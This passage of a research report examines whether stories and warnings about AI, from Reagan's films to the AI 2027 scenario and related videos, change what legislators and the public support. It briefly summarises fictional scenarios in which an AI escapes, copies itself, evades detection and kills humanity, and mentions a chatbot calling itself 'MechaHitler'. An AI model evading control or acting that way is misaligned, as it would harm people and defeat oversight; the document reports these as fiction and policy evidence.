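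Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage. This fits Cox's belief that stories have the most effect on subjects people haven't thought about, but these offices were also more likely to engage with expert information, so the legislators may just have wanted to learn about AI. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more. Schiff and Schiff point out that this is a problem for advocates, because the legislatures with the least access to information are also the hardest to reach.

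### Trials in which stories did not help

Trials on other subjects give less reason to send stories to legislators. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) analysed responses from 623 state legislators about public spending on childcare. Some read a story about Alisha and Jason, a couple in Denver who can't find affordable care for their two children. Others read the same argument for the policies without the couple, a combination of the story and the argument, or nothing.

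The story didn't raise support for the policies. It also made legislators less willing to discuss them with colleagues, introduce them for debate or ask staff for a briefing. On a seven-point scale, willingness was 0.36 points (about 0.23 SDs) lower among those who had read the story than among those who had read nothing. This matters for the Overton window because legislators take these steps to get a policy discussed. Readers of the story also agreed more with objections to the policies, such as the view that parents should plan to stay at home with young children.

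The fall in willingness was only just statistically significant (*p* = .044), and the researchers tested several outcomes, so it may be due to chance. The lack of any benefit is harder to dismiss, because the same messages had increased support among the general public that autumn. Winett and colleagues suggest that legislators read stories more sceptically because they have budgets to balance and use stories strategically themselves. Many had also debated childcare before. Their views already depended mostly on party, with Republicans almost three points less supportive than Democrats. They might be less resistant to stories about a newer subject such as superintelligence.

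They advise advocates to consider starting with constituents, who, once persuaded, can give legislators "political permission" to change position. This is close to Overton's own account of how policy changes. It would also mean that a story can help change a law even if it persuades none of the legislators who read it.

Stories also did worse in a smaller Canadian trial. Bochon, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy*, invited 263 policymakers and advisers in the Northwest Territories to a ten-minute online briefing. Half the invitations included the stories of two women whom government policies had affected. Four of the people who received the stories attended (3.0%), compared with ten of the others (7.7%), a difference that chance could explain (*p* = .09). Fourteen people in each group had accepted the invitation, so the groups differed only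 in how many of those people then attended.

The organisers then telephoned people who had not replied and heard reasons that a well-chosen story can't do much about. The most common was that people were busy at the advertised time and hadn't noticed the alternatives. Some were away for the hunting season, and some city councillors had assistants who read their email but couldn't accept invitations for them.

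Who tells a story may matter more than whether an email includes one. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five trials in which Penn State researchers emailed federal and state policymakers about substance use, an issue the recipients already championed. Each trial involved between about 6,000 and 11,000 emails. When senders described their own experience of substance use, or why they had come to study it, more recipients clicked on the fact sheet. When senders told somebody else's story, engagement didn't improve and sometimes fell. Elizabeth Long, who led the research, thinks that telling someone else's story may seem inauthentic.

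If the same holds for AI, an engineer who describes leaving a company over its safety practices should get more attention from legislators than a lobbyist who retells the engineer's story. Nobody can give a first-hand account of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. That may matter less for fiction, since readers don't expect a novelist to have lived through the plot, but the trials didn't test fiction.

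Officials tend to say they want local facts. *Effectively communicating with local policymakers* (Dodson, Parks and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 331 elected local officials in the United States each read one of four briefs on how zoning affects obesity: a conventional brief, one built around stories, one that presented risks in everyday terms, and a mixture. Officials rated no version significantly higher than the others, though with only about 83 people reading each version, the trial could have missed a modest advantage for stories. But 92% said data on their own area were important in deciding what to work on, and those who said so were much more likely to expect to use the brief.

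### Whether Congress follows public discussion

If stories work better on the public than on legislators, the next question is whether public discussion then draws legislators in. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined this for AI between 2017 and 2019. He collected 4.9 million Twitter posts by members of the public with the AI hashtag, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 articles in The New York Times. He then used keywords to sort the posts and articles by whether they mentioned innovation, ethics or international competition.

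In weeks when public posting rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress wrote about 1.5 more posts on AI than their weekly average of 6.7, an increase of 22%. An equivalent rise in Congress's posts was associated with only a 2% increase in public posts. A second analysis, which used earlier weeks to predict later ones, had similar results. Public posts accounted for 9% to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

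This is some evidence that the public leads, but Schiff cautions that it doesn't prove causation. A product launch might prompt enthusiasts to post on Monday and a senator to post on Thursday, even if the senator never saw their posts. The increase is also tiny, at one or two extra posts a week from the whole of Congress.

The relation also depended on the subject, as the table shows.

| Subject of the posts | Increase in Congress's posts when public posts rose by one SD | *p*-value |
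|---|---|---|
| All AI posts | 22.4% | .003 |
| Innovation | 20.2% | .015 |
| Ethics | 13.1% | .149 |
| International competition | 3.7% | .733 |

Schiff concludes that the public influenced Congress only when it talked about AI in general or AI's economic promise. This conclusion may be too strong for ethics. Members of Congress wrote only 413 posts about AI ethics in three years, so the data could easily miss a real effect.

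Congress did become interested in ethics, however, apparently without much prompting from the public. Over the three years, the share of its AI posts that concerned ethics rose from almost zero to about half, while the share of the public's rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%. Schiff's dissertation describes the American AI agenda of those years as mainly "expert-driven", which favours campaigners who focus on meeting officials. But most people who posted with an AI hashtag in 2018 were not ordinary voters, and a film that got ordinary voters talking might have had a different effect.

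CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) summarises research in which state legislators responded both to their constituents and to national politicians, and most strongly to politically engaged partisans in their own states. A film that a few thousand party activists argue about could therefore influence these legislators more than a film that millions of people enjoy but soon forget.

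### Four presidents' stories

Advocates of storytelling often point to presidents who changed course after a film or a book. Judging such an anecdote requires knowing whether the president saw the work and reacted to it, and whether the policy was already under way. The table gives the dates for four of the best-known cases.

| Story | When the president saw or read it | Work already under way | Decision that followed |
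|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day After* | October 1983 | Reagan's 1981 proposal to scrap medium-range missiles | Treaty with the Soviet Union, December 1987 |
| *WarGames* | June 1983 | Pentagon computer-security centre, from 1981 | Directive on computer security, September 1984 |
| *The Andromeda Strain* | No reliable date | Defence secretary's request for a review, April 1969 | End of the biological weapons programme, November 1969 |
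| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* | A weekend in 2023 | Executive order in preparation by July 2023 | Order on AI, October 2023 |

Reagan watched a tape of the film *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before its broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". But he concluded that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war", which supporters of his existing policy could also have written.

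He already held the second half of that view by April 1982, when he said in a radio address that nobody could win a nuclear war and that nobody must ever fight one. The treaty that people credit to the film abolished American and Soviet land-based medium-range missiles, which is essentially what he had proposed in November 1981. His policy also did not soften when the film came out. His secretary of state, George Shultz, went on ABC straight after the broadcast to defend the policy, and within days new American missiles were arriving in West Germany and the Soviet negotiators had walked out.

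Reagan did become more conciliatory in early 1984, but he had other reasons. The previous autumn, officers had briefed him on the plan for fighting a nuclear war, and he later learned that a NATO exercise that November had alarmed Soviet leaders. In his memoirs he compared the briefing with the film, so the film may have helped him picture what the officers were describing. The treaty also needed a willing Soviet leader, and Mikhail Gorbachev didn't take office until 1985. The much-repeated story that Reagan sent the director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram thanking him for his part in the treaty seems to be untrue, and Meyer has called it a myth. The treaty would probably have been much the same without the film.

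**Reagan and *WarGames*.** The steps from film to policy are more specific in this case. *WarGames* is about a teenager who breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. Reagan saw it at Camp David in June 1983, the weekend it opened. According to *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber conflict by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145, that gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting government computers.

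Specialists had been warning about such break-ins since the 1960s, and President Carter had issued a directive on protecting government communications in 1977. Real hackers also made news in the summer of 1983, when the FBI caught a group of young men from Milwaukee who had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and elsewhere. So some directive was likely before long. The film seems to have brought a technical problem to the president's attention sooner, and Vessey could answer his question because experts had already studied the problem.

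Of the four cases, this one best supports Harris's idea of reaching one powerful person. It has little to do with the Overton window, because no politician would have looked extreme for wanting secure military computers. Congress cared more about who would be in charge, and in 1987 it passed a law that made a civilian standards bureau responsible for civilian agencies' unclassified systems.

No good source seems to show that Crichton's novel *The Andromeda Strain* influenced policy under Nixon. The book, published in May 1969, is about a lethal organism that a military satellite brings back to Earth. The obvious decision to link it to is Nixon's announcement that November that the United States would give up biological weapons. But his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review of the whole programme on 30 April, before the book came out.

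Laird had plenty of other reasons. In March 1968, thousands of sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah after a trial of nerve gas. Scientific advisers then told the White House that biological weapons were unreliable, and unnecessary because the country had nuclear ones. Nixon may have read and enjoyed the novel, but the review would have taken place without it, and there were strong arguments for the same result.

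There is a stronger case that a television programme influenced policy. In February 1969, Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, watched an NBC documentary on chemical and biological weapons with his wife, who asked him what he knew about them. He knew very little, and began questioning the Pentagon in public. The programme was journalism, not fiction, and its influence came through a legislator who could not make the decision himself.

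President Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening scenes. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about". Reed's account is first-hand, but he didn't claim that the film led to the executive order of 30 October 2023. He told the same reporter that Biden had also seen fake AI images of himself and heard how software can clone a voice.

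Biden would have issued the order without the film. His staff had published principles for AI in October 2022, and he had joined a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies in May 2023. On 21 July, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, the White House announced that it was preparing an executive order. The film is very unlikely to have prompted that plan in nine days. At most, it may have led Biden to push officials to finish faster or go further, and Reed's remark doesn't establish either.

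### Why remembered cases mislead

People know these four anecdotes because a decision followed, and nobody keeps a list of the films that presidents watched and ignored. The Reagans saw more than 300 films at Camp David, but only two of them regularly appear in arguments about the power of fiction.

Coincidence alone could produce a good number of anecdotes. Suppose a president watches 300 films, and one in 20 happens to be about something the government decides on within the next two years. That gives 15 pairs of film and decision, even if the films have no influence. A writer who looks back from the decisions will find the most striking pairs and leave out the rest.

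If both of Reagan's films did change policy, the success rate would be about two in 300, not far below the one in 100 that Harris guessed for stories in general. But a president had already chosen to watch these films. Most films never reach a president, so a studio planning one about AI should expect a much lower chance of changing policy.

Advocates of storytelling also tend to cite cases they approve of. Nixon watched *Patton*, a film about an aggressive American general, more than once in the weeks before he sent troops into Cambodia in April 1970. The evidence that the film strengthened his resolve is about as good as the evidence that *The Day After* weakened Reagan's, but advocates rarely mention Nixon's case.

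The witnesses have reasons to embellish, too. A director likes to hear that a film helped end the Cold War, and an aide who wants coverage of an executive order on AI knows that reporters will enjoy a detail about Tom Cruise. Diaries and dated memos are much better evidence than interviews given years later, but even Reagan's diary records only what he felt that day. He couldn't know what he would have done if he had watched something else.

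A fairer study would begin with a list of every film a president watched. Researchers who didn't know what happened next could note which policy each film might affect and in which direction. They could then compare the government's later decisions on those subjects with its decisions on similar subjects that none of the films covered.

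## What stories and warnings about advanced AI have been measured to do

Most evidence about presidents and films comes from diaries and the memories of aides. Vice President JD Vance's case is better documented, because he said in a recorded interview that he had read a scenario about superintelligence, almost certainly *AI 2027*, which had been published less than two months earlier. *AI 2027* has since reached millions of people, directly or through videos, but no experiment seems to have tested its effect on readers. Experiments on messages about AI have used much shorter texts, mostly warnings or arguments rather than stories.

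### *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains a system called Agent-1 in late 2025 and uses it to speed up its own AI research. In mid-2026 China's leader begins to nationalise AI research, and Chinese spies plan to steal OpenBrain's work. In January 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to survive on its own, copy itself and avoid detection. By September, according to Inference Magazine's summary, AI does all the research, about 50 times faster than in 2025. Most governments know nothing about this until a whistleblower tells The New York Times.

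A committee of officials and company heads then has to choose between protecting the lead over China and making sure the AI has the goals its makers intended. In one of the story's two endings, the committee races ahead and the AI kills everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and spends more on alignment. People survive, new medicines arrive every week and most of the public lives on a basic income, but power passes to the few who control the AI.

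Governments don't ban superintelligence in either ending of *AI 2027*, so a reader could become familiar with the danger but not with the strictest policy against it. The sequel, *AI 2040*, comes closer to a ban, because the United States and China agree to stop AI from rapidly improving itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it "a wish list" rather than another prediction. Many voters would find even this cautious plan bizarre. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that in this slower future the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

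*AI 2027* is written as a story with specific dates because, its writers say, claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague". Writing out the whole sequence made them notice questions they had missed, and specific predictions let other people check later who was right. They drafted one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging. The writers say they aimed for accuracy and that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". Inference Magazine's reviewer thought it could be read as a forecast or as speculative fiction that tries to convert readers to its writers' beliefs, and recommended reading it both ways.

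The date in the title has caused misunderstandings. When the scenario came out, its writers thought 2027 was the most likely single year for human-level AI to arrive, but the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance were somewhat later. They added a note explaining this in November 2025.

Part of the gap comes from the way a story treats delays. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance of happening. Each will probably not happen, so none of them belongs in the most likely story. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is:

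1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

If a writer picks the most likely event at every step, the story will leave out delays even when a delay at some point is likely. Readers who take the story's dates as the middle of the forecast will then expect events too soon.

### Who read it

The AI Futures Project counted almost a million visitors to the scenario's website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 people watched one long interview with two of the scenario's writers. Kokotajlo also appeared on The New York Times's technology podcast and with Glenn Beck, whose thriller had helped popularize the term "Overton window" 15 years earlier. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the scenario as "read by millions, including US Vice President Vance". That figure may be right by now, but people can visit the website without reading the scenario, which is as long as a short book.

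The claim that Vance read *AI 2027* is well supported. In an interview with Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2025) mentioned that his previous guest had been prophesying "imminent AI-driven doom". Vance replied that he hadn't listened to that podcast but had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", without naming the paper. The guest was Kokotajlo, who had discussed the forecast for 2027 in Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, published six days earlier. thezvi, in *AI #117*, also concludes that Vance meant *AI 2027*.

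Vance's other answers suggest that the scenario had not convinced him of its central claim, that AI will transform the world within a few years. He expected "a relatively slow pace of change" and compared AI with cash machines, which he said had left the country with more bank tellers than before. He worried more about teenagers forming attachments to chatbots and about the collapse of cybersecurity. Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

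Vance's answer resembles the committee's dilemma in *AI 2027*, but politicians had been making the same argument about China for years. thezvi found the answer more encouraging than expected because it seemed to leave room for a pause that included China. Without a record of how Vance would have answered in March 2025, nobody can tell whether the scenario changed his mind. thezvi also notes that Ivanka Trump had read *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the approach of superintelligence, so a writer doesn't need a story to reach people close to a president.

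At a congressional hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* (U.S. Congress, 2025). He told his colleagues that the army of machines on the screen was a form of human-level AI, that China was making an all-out push to dominate such AI, and that the "nightmare scenario" should be a wake-up call. The film has nothing to do with China, and its makers could not have predicted this use. A studio that makes a film about superintelligence today can't choose which policy a politician will attach to it.

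### The videos and the story in the 2025 book

In July 2025, 80,000 Hours released a video based on *AI 2027*. In *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025), the organization wrote that it was time for "the broader public to enter the conversation". The team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. According to Messinger and Floyd's *New Video* (2026), the video had 8.9 million views by December and had passed 10 million by March 2026.

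By December, people had watched the video for 1.4 million hours, or about nine minutes per view, which is 29% of its length. Many viewers must therefore have stopped watching long before the AI killed anyone. Even if each of the 10 million views had come from a different American adult, the video would have reached only about 4% of American adults. If it raised support for a policy among those viewers by 3 points, the average effect in field experiments, national support would rise by about 0.1 points.

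The video cost about $160,000 including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched. The team doesn't know who the viewers are or whether they do anything differently afterwards. It guesses that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a 300th of an hour spent reading the organisation's website, so the equivalent of one reading hour cost between 33 cents and $33.

A good story probably helped attract this audience. Videos about *AI 2027* by the BBC and another YouTube channel also did far better than those channels' usual videos, so the first video's success didn't depend entirely on its presenter or lighting. But the team also advertised the first video to 500,000 newsletter subscribers and kept testing new titles and thumbnails. Its second video, which told the true story of a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", cost slightly more and had 2.7 million views by December, though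 it had been online for three months less than the first.

One critic complained that the *AI 2027* video told a story without making an argument. Messinger and Floyd, who work on the videos, felt that they had not been stating their main message directly, so they based their third video on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The book centres on an invented story about an AI called Sable, which releases a virus and eventually causes human extinction. The video dramatises this story but also sets out the book's argument and includes interviews with people who disagree about it, among them a serving congressman and a former AI adviser to President Trump.

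The first comments on the announcement suggest how hard it is to make a story about superintelligence both accurate and easy to follow. One viewer couldn't work out why the virus stopped after reaching a tenth of the population, or why Sable did what it did next. The viewer accepted that people might not understand a superintelligence's reasons, but thought the video should have said so. Another praised the production but feared that it was too technical for a general audience, and asked whether the team had tested it on one. Novelists normally give a villain a motive that readers can follow, so writers who believe that a superintelligence's motives would be obscure have to choose between a satisfying plot and an accurate one.

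### Several futures instead of one

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote the five scenarios in *The future of AI* for officials who need to test policies. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one developer or many control the result. Each has two endings and comes with a list of its assumptions so that readers can see which ones have failed.

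In the "Plateau" scenario, progress stalls in 2026 because companies run short of good data and investors lose patience. In one ending, AI becomes a cheap and useful tool. In the other, a final, enormous training run succeeds, a rival releases a similar system for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards. After a wave of cyberattacks, the United States, the European Union and China hurriedly ban the open release of the most powerful models.

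AI progress did not stall in 2026, so the main part of "Plateau" is already wrong. An official who had planned around that scenario alone would be in trouble, but one who had used all five would still have four. The second ending could also come about without a slowdown, since a powerful open system would be just as easy to misuse.

Officials who read ten endings are less likely to mistake any of them for a prediction. But the set is a poor way to reach the public, because few people will read ten endings for pleasure. The number of readers would also be a bad measure of success, because CFG would have achieved what it intended if just one ministry spent a day with these scenarios and found a gap in an emergency plan.

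### A victim or a statistic

The clearest experiment on stories about AI had 1,794 participants in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each read a short text about one AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. For each risk, some participants read about what happened to a particular victim, and others read statistics on the scale of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

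Concern rose after both versions, but significantly more after the one with a victim. Participants found that version more vivid, and the researchers attributed the larger increase to vividness, based on a mediation analysis. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the main result, for the same reason that the estimates for psychological closeness are weaker in the *As-If Machine* experiments.

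The most effective text was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. The other stories came from news reports, but this one described an invented future, which suggests that fiction can worry people about something that hasn't happened. But most readers already know what a nerve agent is and that people have used them to kill. None of the texts described how a superintelligence would take over, which is harder to imagine.

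Extinction is also an awkward subject for this method, because it would kill eight billion people and a story can follow only a few. A writer can still focus on one family, much as *The Day After* focused on a few households in Kansas and Missouri.

One reader of the results objected that raising concern is a poor goal unless people also come to understand something true. A vivid story about a danger that doesn't exist would presumably raise concern too. The researchers similarly thought that the television series *Chernobyl* might have made people too afraid of nuclear power.

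### Warnings and arguments

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that it "thinks", changes how people see it. To check whether any text could change people's views in one sitting, they gave a separate group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published nonfiction articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. The excerpts included a comparison with nuclear weapons.

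Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a reading test, which left 97 Doomsday readers. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as worse than they had before, and they became less confident that testing can make AI safe. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, was about 147,000 for the first change and 37 for the second. A large Bayes factor is strong evidence that opinions changed, but it doesn't measure how much they changed.

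The result on testing is less secure than its factor suggests, because participants answered different questions about it before and after reading. If the second set invited more doubt, confidence would have fallen anyway. The evidence was inconclusive on whether reading changed views about humans losing control of AI, the danger campaigners most want people to take seriously. Views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. Hou and colleagues also compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, although four groups who had read more neutral articles could have served as a control.

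The main comparison used those four groups, 718 people in all. Half had read that nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do" or similar phrases, and the others had read versions without the human comparisons. The wording made no substantial difference to their views. Critics worry that such language misleads people, and a story about AI almost has to give the machine something like intentions. But the language alone seems to have little effect, at least in a single sitting.

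*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a test of an argument at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the argument in his book. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered matching surveys before and after the event. The surveys asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded.

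The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. They differ because people chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range. The median of 89 answers is the 45th in order of size, so a few people moving up one range can raise it by 20 points. The mean is the better guide because 54 people didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

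The less people had known about the subject, the more they tended to move:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This fits Cox's belief that persuasion works best on subjects people haven't yet thought about, although people here were persuaded by an argument. The fall among experts comes from just two people.

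The general public may not respond in the same way, because this audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its average estimate was already 50.5% at the start. AI researchers gave an average of 16.2% on a similar question in 2023. There was no control group, and Soares helped to write the study of his own talk. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave early, the average change among everyone who came was smaller than the measured change.

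The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint, which O'Sullivan also makes, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. In three experiments published in 2025, 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which already worried them much more.

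This is good evidence against the complaint as it applies to the public, but weaker evidence about governments, because a voter can worry about two dangers at once more easily than a legislature can pass two difficult laws in one session. O'Sullivan's examples were mostly about how officials had spent their time.

### Whether talk of extinction mobilises people

Making people more concerned doesn't necessarily make them act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that warnings of extinction have failed to produce a movement and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public to act on the risks of AI, and a third works for CFG.

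Their main evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025, which worked as follows:

1. The researchers wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk.
2. Each participant saw four messages at a time, chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling.
3. Each did this 15 times, so each message came up about three times per person.
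4. The researchers used the choices to score the messages and averaged the scores by theme.

Jobs ranked first, and children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

The method makes people choose between messages, so they can't call every one excellent, but it can only rank the messages against one another. One theme would have come first and another last even if all 18 messages, or none of them, would have moved people to write to their representative. The researchers wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a politician, but they didn't observe anyone doing either.

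Storytelling did badly in this survey, but the survey barely tested it. The researchers describe one message about mental health as storytelling. Its speaker had found AI helpful as a therapist, but then lost confidence in what was real. The message did so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme. It was only a sentence long, which gave readers no time to care about the speaker, so its failure is little evidence of how a novel would do, or even the short texts in the experiment on victims.

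The table compares the five studies.

| Study | What people received | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment on victims | A story about one victim | Statistics on the same risk | Concern about AI rose more after the story |
| Hou and colleagues | A warning, in published articles | The same people's earlier answers | Views of AI's effect on society became more negative |
| Kestin and Soares | An argument, in a talk and discussion | The same people's earlier answers | The average estimate of the risk rose by 6 points |
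| Hoes and Gilardi | A warning, in news headlines | Headlines about present harms or benefits | Concern about catastrophe rose, and concern about present harms didn't fall |
| *From Catastrophic to Concrete* | Short messages, mostly warnings | One another | Existential risk ranked last |

Only the first study gave people a story in the ordinary sense. None of these results shows a change in support for a particular law or in what people think their neighbours accept, and none shows an effect that lasted a week. The Harvard study came closest to asking about policy. The share of people who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, but a politician could agree with that statement without supporting any restriction on AI companies.

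The findings also conflict less than they seem to, because a message can be the least appealing of 18 at a glance and still persuade someone who listens to an hour of argument for it. The survey is therefore more relevant to a campaigner writing an advertisement, and the Harvard event to one who already has a live audience.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives three psychological reasons why talk of extinction should fail. People defend themselves against reminders of death by clinging to what they already believe. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario such as *AI 2027* feels unrealistic. And they engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. The first reason fits poorly with the Harvard and Doomsday results, in which people moved towards the warnings, although they had either chosen to listen or been paid to read. The third fits better with other research,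 in which people who wrote themselves into a story about satellites came to care more about satellites.

Surveys at the time found little change in viewers' attitudes after *The Day After*, so the film may not have worked. The paper assumes it did and tries to explain how, if reminders of death put people off. It says that in 1983 millions of people still remembered bombed cities, so nuclear war didn't feel abstract.

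In its data on internet searches, searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through every famous warning, including a 2023 statement signed by hundreds of researchers and the heads of leading AI companies. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a teenager named Adam Raine. This fits the experiment on victims, because interest rose sharply when the news was about a named person with a family. News coverage may have produced some of the searches directly, since articles about the deaths also discussed regulation.

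Jobs may be a less useful subject for campaigners than their top ranking suggests. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. Children's safety doesn't have that problem, because voters in both parties expect the government to protect children. But a legislator who responds to Adam Raine's death will probably start with rules for chatbots that talk to teenagers, and a company could follow all of those rules and still build a superintelligence.

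## What widened the range of AI policies under discussion from 2023 to 2026

By December 2026, proposals from members of Congress included three that would each let the government block a dangerous AI model and a bill that would ban superintelligence. Hardly any American politician was suggesting such measures at the start of 2023. Stories, warnings, better AI and accidents could all have contributed, but they came so close together that nobody can say how much each one mattered.

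### How far the range moved

Before 2023, even people who feared superintelligence rarely discussed slowing it down. AI Impacts' December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the reasons they gave. Some thought a delay would only postpone death by a few years. Others thought it "absurdly ambitious" to convince enough people of the danger, or didn't want to alienate friends who were building AI.

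In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. That May, hundreds of researchers and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it didn't name a policy. In October 2025 the institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. Most of the signatories were not politicians, so these documents show which demands respected people would sign but not whether a politician could safely support them.

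In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the text that Reece (2026) posted, they thought society "may need the option to buy time". Anthropic's chief executive then went further. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He still thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. His plan has three steps:

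1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed legislation that would include speed limits to stop AI from fully automating its own improvement. But it still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", so Amodei's essays are evidence that slower development became respectable, not that a pause or a ban did. His position may also differ from what a politician could support, because a chief executive doesn't have to win elections. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic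 was winning the race and preparing to go public, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself.

The proposals in Congress are better evidence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference from the others | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
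| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | A Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Companies need approval before releasing a model | A Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government can limit how fast capabilities grow | Two Democrats and a Republican |

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

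On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Almost any government could accept this principle, so it is weaker evidence about the strict end of the range than the American bills are.

The range seems to have widened rather than shifted, because politicians can still defend very light rules. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". At the strict end, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence, but their bill doesn't show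 that a politician in a competitive seat could support a ban.

### The possible causes in order

The table lists the main changes alongside events that might have caused them. The dates for most of the September 2026 events come from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

| Date | Change in the debate | Possible causes at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| March to May 2023 | Pause letter and extinction statement | Release of ChatGPT (November 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023) |
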